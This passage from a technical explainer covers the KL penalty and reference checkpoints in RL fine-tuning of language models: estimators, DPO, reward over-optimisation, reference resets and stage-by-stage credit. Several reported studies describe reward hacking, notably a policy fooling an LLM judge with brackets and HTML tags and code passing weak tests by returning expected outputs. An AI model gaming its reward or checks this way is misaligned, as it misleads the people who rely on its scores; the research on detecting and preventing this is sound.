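| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing each result by their total, 1.98, gives the optimal policy. A policy that always gave response C would receive the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference would be log 10, or 2.30 nats. Its net score would be −0.30, below the reference's 0.40.

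A response that the reference almost never gives therefore stays rare unless its reward is large relative to β. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the same multiplier of 7.39 would leave it below one in 100,000. To become as likely as a response that the reference gives nearly every time, C would need a reward 13.8β higher, which is 13.8 at β = 1 but only 0.69 at β = 0.05. The formula gives only the end point, and the policy would still have to sample C during training to reach it.

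With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and keeps the relative proportions of the correct answers the same. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from the formula that every response the reference can produce keeps some probability, so the optimum cannot collapse onto a single response. This guarantee is weak in practice, because at β = 0.05, scoring one point below another response cuts a response's probability relative to that other response by a factor of about 485 million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes and that the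 KL penalty only counteracts this, so β needs careful tuning.

### What the penalty is for

The most common reason for the penalty is that reward models are unreliable. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses produced by the SFT checkpoint or a model close to it, so its scores are most accurate on that kind of text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes keeping the policy near such text as the penalty's main purpose. However, the policy still maximises the same faulty reward, only within a smaller region, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge".

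The penalty also keeps the language fluent. Checking only the final number gives clear working and broken sentences the same reward, but the reference gives broken sentences very low probability. Suppose the policy uses a strange token half the time where the reference would use it once in a million times. The log ratio for that token is 13.1, so at β = 0.05 each use incurs a penalty of 0.66, about two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer. The penalty also helps preserve other things the reference does well that the reward doesn't measure, along with the reference's bad habits.

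Finally, developers can use the reference to measure how far the policy has drifted. Divergence in nats is easier to interpret than a number of training steps, whose effect depends on the learning rate and batch size. In the ticket problem from the first section, the reference is right a quarter of the time. A policy that always gave one of those right answers, in the same proportions, would diverge from the reference by only log 4, or 1.39 nats. Sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n) gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n by the standard formula, or 1.84 nats for n = 16.

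Divergence from the reference is most useful for comparing policies trained with the same method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that RL moved the policy much further from the reference than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

### Computing the penalty token by token

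Training programs can't sum the divergence over every possible response, so they estimate it from responses sampled from the policy. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the program can run each sampled response through both models and subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's at each token.

The comparison with the reference checkpoint can enter training through the reward or the loss. InstructGPT's PPO set-up lowers the reward at each token by β times the difference in log-probability between the model being trained and the reference, and adds the reward model's score for the whole response at the last token. GRPO instead adds a penalty term to the loss and differentiates it with the other terms.

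There are also several ways to estimate the divergence from the two probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The true divergence is 0.192 nats. The table shows what three common estimators return for each sampled token, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's.

| Estimator | Formula | First token | Second token | Average |
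|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log ρ | 0.69 | −0.56 | 0.192 |
| K2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.207 |
| K3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.192 |

The K1 estimator is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. K2 is slightly wrong on average. K3 is correct on average and varies little here, which explains its popularity.

Training depends on the gradient, though, and a good estimate of the divergence can have a bad gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked through the combinations for K1 and K3 with freshly sampled responses:

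- **K1 in the reward** gives the correct gradient on average.
- **K1 in the loss** gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty does nothing except add noise.
- **K3 in the loss**, the usual GRPO choice, gives the gradient of a different quantity, the token-level divergence with the policy and the reference swapped.
- **K3 in the reward** gives a badly biased gradient. If the policy samples a token to which it gives probability 0.001 and the reference gives 0.5, K1 is −6.2, which becomes a bonus and pulls the policy back towards the reference. K3 is about +493, which becomes a huge penalty for moving in the right direction.

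Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, and K1 in the loss was unstable at several. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, and K1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative advantage of K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Larger values of β lowered performance in both stable set-ups. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, likewise found that smaller values worked better for 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics, though their reference was a sharpened version of the starting model. Both studies used verifiable rewards, where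 there is less for the penalty to prevent.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did help when the samples were out of date. Large training systems often generate responses with a policy several updates old to avoid leaving hardware idle. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way was unstable without a penalty, but either of the two sound set-ups stabilized it with β at only 0.005.

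Other work has tried to improve the estimators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes K3+, a hybrid that takes its value from K3 and its gradient from K2. This gradient is unbiased when the samples come from the current policy. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which covers models that don't write strictly from left to right, K3 produced occasional extreme spikes that derailed training, while K2 stayed smooth. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. In sentiment-control tests, this method trained more stably and more often gave the best available reward for a given divergence.

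A cruder remedy is to cap the log ratio. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the cap limits how much any one sample can contribute but introduces an error that more data doesn't remove. These problems make published values of β hard to compare. Depending on the software, setting β to 0.05 can produce a correct penalty, a penalty on something else, or no penalty.

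### What a second model costs

A frozen model takes less memory than one in training. In typical mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser, the policy needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen copy needs 2. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 112 gigabytes for the policy and 14 for the reference, not counting the memory used for generation. The reference must also process every sampled response, which takes roughly a third of the computation of a training pass over the same text.

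Developers can avoid keeping a separate reference model in memory throughout training. If they train only a LoRA adapter on top of the SFT checkpoint, switching the adapter off recovers the reference. In DPO the responses are fixed in advance, so the program can compute the reference's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model.

### The reference in DPO

DPO has no separate penalty term, but the same checkpoint appears in the denominators of its loss. The three-response example provides a check on the derivation in the first section. At β = 1, the values of β log(π\*/π_ref) are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each minus 0.68, so the differences between responses are unchanged.

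At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and every pair has the same DPO loss, log 2. This is true even if the reference gives the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one, perhaps because the preferred response is longer. The loss depends only on how much the gap between their log probabilities has changed since the start of training. β determines how large a change is needed to reach a given loss. At β = 0.1, the gap must grow by 22 nats before the implied probability of the human preference reaches 90%, and at β = 0.5 by only 4.4. A small β therefore permits more drift from the reference, as it does in PPO.

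The DPO loss constrains only the difference between two log ratios, which compare the policy's probability with the reference's for the preferred and rejected responses. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and the lost probability goes to text that appears in no pair. The reference restrains the policy less in DPO than in PPO, because PPO measures drift from the reference on text the policy generates and DPO does not.

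### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves away from its reference while optimising an imperfect reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

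The proxy score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods, with a describing the early gain and b describing how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For RL, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so with a smaller b the policy can reach a larger d before the score starts to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller b but nearly the same a. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

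Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without the penalty (β = 0). When they turned it on, the proxy score at any given divergence rose but the gold score did not, which widened the gap between them. The penalty's effect was similar to stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference checkpoint but doesn't make the policy better at a given distance.

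DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for RL also fitted DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that the gold score rises and then falls as d increases than it is for the exact formula.

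How far is too far depends on the preference data, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

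where K is the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that a divergence of K nats lets a policy pick roughly the best of e^K responses, but M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the data say nothing about the rest. Beyond that point, extra divergence has no information behind it. The sensible budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

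To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so that proxy's results don't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although √log M fit better in the noise-free tests with larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, with no RL training and no human labels. Logarithmic growth looks well supported in that setting, but using it to set a precise budget for a PPO run would be hard to justify.

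### When the errors have heavy tails

Contrary to the assumption so far, a small divergence may not limit the damage. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies have both an arbitrarily high expected reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction raises the reference's probability of a score above t to 10/t, keeping relative probabilities the same among outputs that score above t and among the rest. This adds at least about 10 to the expected score for any t. The table gives the divergence from the reference for two kinds of tail.

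| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence if the tail is exp(−t) | Divergence if the tail is exp(−√t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

With the lighter tail, extreme scores are so rare under the reference that making them more frequent always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavier tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero. If the extreme scores are errors in the reward model, the policy almost always behaves like the reference, occasionally produces a response with an extreme score, and is no more useful than before. The KL penalty barely increases because KL is an average and these responses are rare.

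Kwa and colleagues also prove that reducing β raises the expected quality without limit if true quality and the reward error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit.

Several things make the bad case less likely in practice. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that RL finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely lead to a different policy. A bounded reward rules the problem out, so it can't arise when the reward is a right-or-wrong check. Clipping a learned reward would also rule it out, but it misrepresents tasks with extreme outcomes, such as trading shares.

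Scores from open reward models also seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, and found distributions close to normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find a sequence that raises the average score more for the same divergence.

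Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept the objection and replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. For order α above 1 it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

and it approaches KL as α approaches 1. It averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so a rare response that has become vastly more likely dominates the total. For the three policies in the table with the heavier tail, the divergence of order 2 is about 5, 86 and 977 nats, rising as KL falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected reward finite for a family of tails that includes this one. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy and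 gold scores in better agreement than KL did. Those experiments imposed heavy tails on the rewards or attacked them with chosen tokens, so they test the remedy and leave open how often anyone needs it.

Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell despite light tails, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence condition fails. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses accurately but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet most of the highest scores will go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. No choice of β corrects those errors, and selecting harder for the score brings quality back down to average.

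One alternative is to steer training towards policies that the reward is more likely to score correctly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. They replace the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which favours flatter regions. In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the answer key. True accuracy held up with the gradient penalty. Without it, the gradients jumped in size just as the policy began to fool the judge, and accuracy collapsed. The method also beat a KL penalty in tests with reward models and rule-based rewards. However, the theory assumes continuous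 actions, whereas text is discrete, and the method offers no protection where a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

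## Which checkpoint should be the reference, and is one still needed?

The SFT checkpoint is the usual reference because it writes fluent text and a learned reward is most accurate near it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as both a language prior and a trust region. But when the reward comes from a right-or-wrong check, there is no reward model to keep accurate, and over a long training run the policy may become much better than the checkpoint it is kept close to. Developers have therefore tried several other references, and some use none.

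| Reference | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | Good answers are already fairly likely after SFT |
| Base model | Good answers are fairly likely without SFT |
| Previous round's final checkpoint | The last round improved the model and didn't exploit the reward |
| Latest policy, copied at intervals | The run is healthy whenever a copy is made |
| Corrections written by a frozen model | The frozen model can find and fix the policy's mistakes |
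| None | The reward stays accurate wherever the policy goes |

### The SFT checkpoint or the base model

If there is no SFT stage, the base model is the natural reference because the policy starts there, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After SFT, a penalty for drifting from the base model also penalizes what SFT taught. Suppose the base model uses the required answer tags 1% of the time and SFT has raised this to nearly 100%. The tags alone then add about log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the divergence from the base model. At β = 0.05, this subtracts 0.23 from the reward before RL has changed anything, whereas the penalty starts at zero if the SFT checkpoint is the reference.

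LoRA adapters make it easy to use the wrong reference. If RL continues to train the same adapter that SFT trained, switching it off to compute the reference probabilities gives the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint. To keep the SFT checkpoint as the reference, developers can merge the SFT adapter into the weights and attach a new one for RL, which is also how Haque and colleagues fixed their frozen-weights problem. They can also save a copy of the SFT adapter and swap it in when computing the reference probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 1% as many parameters takes only about 140 megabytes at 16 bits.

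### Moving the reference during training

DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, using a KL coefficient of 0.001. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it used about 26 references. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose training reaches the optimum in every interval. Each interval then multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from rescaling, and after i intervals the policy is

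$$\pi_i(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{i\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π₀ is the original reference. This is the optimum for the original reference with β divided by i. In the three-response example from the previous section, two intervals at β = 1 give exactly the probabilities in the β = 0.5 row. Real runs don't reach the optimum every 400 steps, but the penalty still limits drift only within each interval and not over the whole run.

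The same formula applies when developers train in rounds and use the last round's final checkpoint as the next reference. If they also update the reward model with new comparisons collected from that checkpoint, it stays accurate near the new reference. Resetting the reference mid-run doesn't update the reward model, which could be a problem when the reward is learned. This doesn't matter when the reward comes from checking responses against an answer key.

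In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), from the NVIDIA group behind ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), tested resetting the reference model during long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in eight successive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored state.

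The clearest evidence comes from the first reset. When the team extended the first run without one, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same data and settings, validation scores kept rising. But the reset also cleared the optimiser state, which might have helped even without a new reference. Several later resets coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt. The finished model gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics and 14 on coding, but those gains reflect the whole training recipe, not only the resets.

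Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained four models against a learned reward and scored the resulting summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored higher than the reference summary.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
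| SFT only | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO, reference resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped GRPO in three of the four models and made little difference to DPO. On Pythia 1B, no value of β with a fixed reference matched the resets, so extra room to drift doesn't explain the gain. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradients shrank only after the reward had levelled off, and that the reward model then became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. The next interval therefore started with a more reliable reward. This suggests resetting well after the reward has levelled off.

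The advantage didn't carry over to general instructions. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the model with 0.5 billion parameters won 17.4% of comparisons with resets and 16.9% with a fixed reference. The corresponding figures were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. Resets also need many more gradient steps. Resetting is also risky if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward, because the new reference includes the exploit and the penalty then helps preserve it.

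### Clipping and the reference

PPO and GRPO still clip their updates when the KL penalty is off, but clipping does not limit total drift, because it compares each update with the policy that sampled the batch, and that policy changes during training. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.01% and each batch raises it by 20%, the largest increase that the clipped objective rewards at ε = 0.2. After 50 batches, its probability is 91%. Relative to a frozen reference, the log ratio for that token would be 9.1 nats, which at β = 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.46 each time the policy samples it.

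The two limits can also be set independently. For the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI set ε to 10, which lets a token become 11 times as likely before clipping takes effect, but kept the penalty for drifting from the reference. A lower value cut off the gradients of too many tokens, and a higher one risked instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a later and also very large model, further limits single updates by leaving out responses with negative advantages if the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them. It also keeps a KL penalty against the reference, with the K3 estimator corrected for samples that are slightly out of date.

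*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the reference and loosens the clipping. With the clipping limit ε at 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The DAPO team found that this made the policy's answers nearly identical early in training, so they raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2.

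### Training without a reference

The best argument for dropping the penalty is that an answer key is just as accurate far from the SFT checkpoint as near it. The useful policy may also be far from that checkpoint. R1-Zero went from short answers to reasoning thousands of tokens long, with frequent checking and backtracking, which its base model rarely produced. A penalty on the total divergence is especially large for long answers. At an average log ratio of 0.1 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer diverges by 1,000 nats. Even with β at 0.001, the penalty cancels the entire reward of 1 for a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions this as a drawback of putting the penalty in the reward, as PPO does. GRPO usually averages the penalty over the tokens instead.

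DAPO argues that the penalty for moving away from the reference is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. This doesn't show that the movement is harmless, and the paper's results don't test the point. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. In its step-by-step comparison, the paper credits the gain to changes in clipping, sampling, loss averaging and the treatment of overlong answers, and no step isolates the effect of removing the penalty.

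OLMo 3 shows that training without the KL penalty can work at 7 billion parameters. According to Karouzos and colleagues, its RL stage omits the penalty and uses a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and about 105,000 prompts. This stage changed the diversity of the Think model's answers far less than SFT had. Mittal and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics for 500 steps, also without the penalty (β = 0). On a set of 500 competition problems, the Llama model's last checkpoint and its best early-stopped checkpoint both scored 51.5%. For the Qwen model, the scores were 66.9% and 66.8%, respectively. Neither model collapsed, although 500 steps is short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

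Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on GSM8K with and without the penalty. The reward came from either a rule that checked the answer and the format or the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the answer key. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems, in per cent. The 0.5B results after training are averages of three runs.

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
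|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| RL without penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| RL with KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely affected the larger model's when the rule assigned the reward. When the judge did, removing the penalty let the larger model learn to fool it with many brackets and new HTML tags, and the model lost its ability to answer correctly. A reward that uses the right answer can therefore still be exploited if a language model decides whether the response matches it.

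### When the penalty still helps

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) had earlier found the same difference between kinds of reward, but had less success with a KL penalty. It trained models on an arithmetic game in which they combine N numbers to reach a target K. PPO without a penalty kept improving when the reward came from checking the result. With a learned reward model, performance rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below the baseline. A strong KL penalty held back learning, and a weak one didn't prevent the fall. The paper's proposed alternative still uses the reference, but only to restrict the policy to tokens that are reasonably likely under the reference.

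Checks written as code can also be gamed or optimised unevenly. A program can pass a weak test suite by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their reward combined correctness with format. Without regularisation, the 0.5B policy over-optimised the format, which was easier to get right. On harder competition problems with a rule-based reward, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions between steps 250 and 1,000, but fell on every harder group. Their gradient penalty fixed both problems. On the format problem, the KL penalty gave lower accuracy than no regularisation.

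Long runs give another reason to keep the penalty. Liu and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training. Even a small penalty (β = 0.0001) slowed the fall, which left GRPO more varied answers to compare. But higher entropy doesn't guarantee better learning. In the same experiments, a tighter lower clipping limit raised entropy without improving results.

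Liu and colleagues think the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, so they had more to preserve. But their light penalty didn't prevent every failure. In their third run, the model kept repeating its answer and failed to stop, so responses suddenly grew longer. The team fixed this by penalising responses that didn't end properly.

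It is therefore reasonable to start without a KL penalty when training a small model with an exact answer check, provided that developers monitor entropy, response length and accuracy on problems outside the training set. With a reward model or a language-model judge, the evidence supports keeping some limit on how far the model moves from the reference.

### A frozen model that corrects the policy

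*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frozen reference model but uses it to refine the policy's answers. This refiner receives a question and the policy's answer, and is instructed to copy a good answer word for word and make minimal corrections to a bad one. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, an SFT loss trains the policy towards it. Otherwise, the correction is discarded. The refiner is never trained, but its corrections change as the policy's answers change.

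They tested this method on dialogue and coding tasks against a fixed KL penalty and no constraint, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and PPO. With the fixed penalty, the reward leveled off. Without a constraint, the policy improved and then collapsed. With the refiner, the reward kept rising even as the policy moved further from its starting point. However, they had deliberately raised the learning rate until training with a fixed reference began to collapse, so the test provides little evidence about lower learning rates.

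They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on programming problems. Its average first-attempt score on four Python benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 29.3% with DAPO and to 33.0% with the refiner added. The refiner increased training time by 48%, from 17.8 to 26.3 hours on four GPUs. The settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO baseline, which may have lowered the baseline's score. The original DAPO has no KL penalty.

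Besides restraining the policy, the refiner receives the reward and makes another attempt at each failed problem, and the policy learns from the attempts that score better. Some of the gain probably comes from these extra solutions, so a fairer comparison would give DAPO 48% more samples. The method also depends on the frozen model being able to correct a policy that is becoming stronger than it, and late in training the refiner improved fewer than 10% of the answers.

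### Protecting behaviour that the reward doesn't measure

A reward for correct mathematics does not train the model to keep refusing dangerous requests. A KL penalty might preserve this behaviour, but it measures drift from the reference model only on the prompts in the training batch. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty protects refusals only indirectly, through weights that both kinds of response share. Developers could add harmful requests to the batch and give every response to them the same reward. The GRPO advantages for those prompts would then be zero, so only the penalty would affect how the model is trained on them.

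Even then, the policy would keep whatever faults the reference has. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the SFT reference with a separate safety constraint. A classifier scores each response for harm, and training applies a penalty when the average score exceeds a set limit. The KL penalty preserves existing behaviour, while the harm penalty can improve on it. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's responses to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, though this result reflects the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

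The same kind of anchor can also work during SFT. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on mathematics and on code. In some runs, the SFT loss included an added term, β times the KL divergence from the original model, computed over the whole vocabulary at each position. They then measured changes in refusals, truthfulness, bias, instruction following and other behaviour, making 112 comparisons with the original models across the two models and two tasks. They counted a fine-tuned model as equivalent to the original in a comparison if a statistical test placed the change within 5 percentage points.

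| β during SFT | Average change (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest had very little effect. The penalty partly protected alignment, if that means keeping the models' earlier behaviour, but it reversed helpful changes as well as harmful ones because it applies to all drift. Each setting had only one training run. A large enough β would eliminate drift by preventing the model from learning the new task, so developers need to compare these figures with task scores before choosing β.

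RL with verifiable rewards changed behaviour less than ordinary SFT in the same study, by an average of 1.53 points across four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But all of those RL runs included a KL penalty (β = 0.005). Repeating them with β = 0 would show whether the reference kept the models' behaviour stable or learning from their own responses was enough.

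## How can a gain be credited to one stage?

Reports on new models often list a score for every checkpoint and credit each stage with the change. With one SFT stage and one RL stage, the accounting is

$$S_{\text{final}} = S_{\text{base}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{base}})}_{\text{SFT gain}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{SFT}})}_{\text{RL gain}}$$

This equation always holds because the base and SFT scores cancel. It would hold even if RL had only brought out something that SFT taught, or if any further training would have raised the score by the same amount. Each gain describes what a stage did from one starting checkpoint.

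The same training stage can raise one checkpoint's score and lower another's. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes responses and a larger teacher provides a training signal for every token. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's average score on seven mathematics and science tests by 10.3 points, to about 29%. It lowered the score of an RL-trained copy of the same model from 38.5% to 28.4%. Both finished at nearly the same score, so the size and direction of the change depended almost entirely on the starting score.

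### Several treatments of one checkpoint

A better comparison is between copies of one checkpoint trained in different ways. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. The released models go through RL before DPO. The researchers tested instruction following with IFEval, whose prompts contain constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and with Multi-IF, which extends this kind of test to several turns and languages.

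They also tried two kinds of DPO. In online DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, in this case from 24 other models.

| Training after SFT | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
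| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

On IFEval, online DPO adds 5.9 points by itself but 3.8 after RL, so 2.1 points of its gain overlap with RL's. On Multi-IF, it adds 7.4 points by itself but only 1.5 after RL, so 5.9 points overlap. DPO without RL can therefore produce most of RL's improvement on Multi-IF, but someone who saw only the released checkpoints would conclude that it does little for that benchmark.

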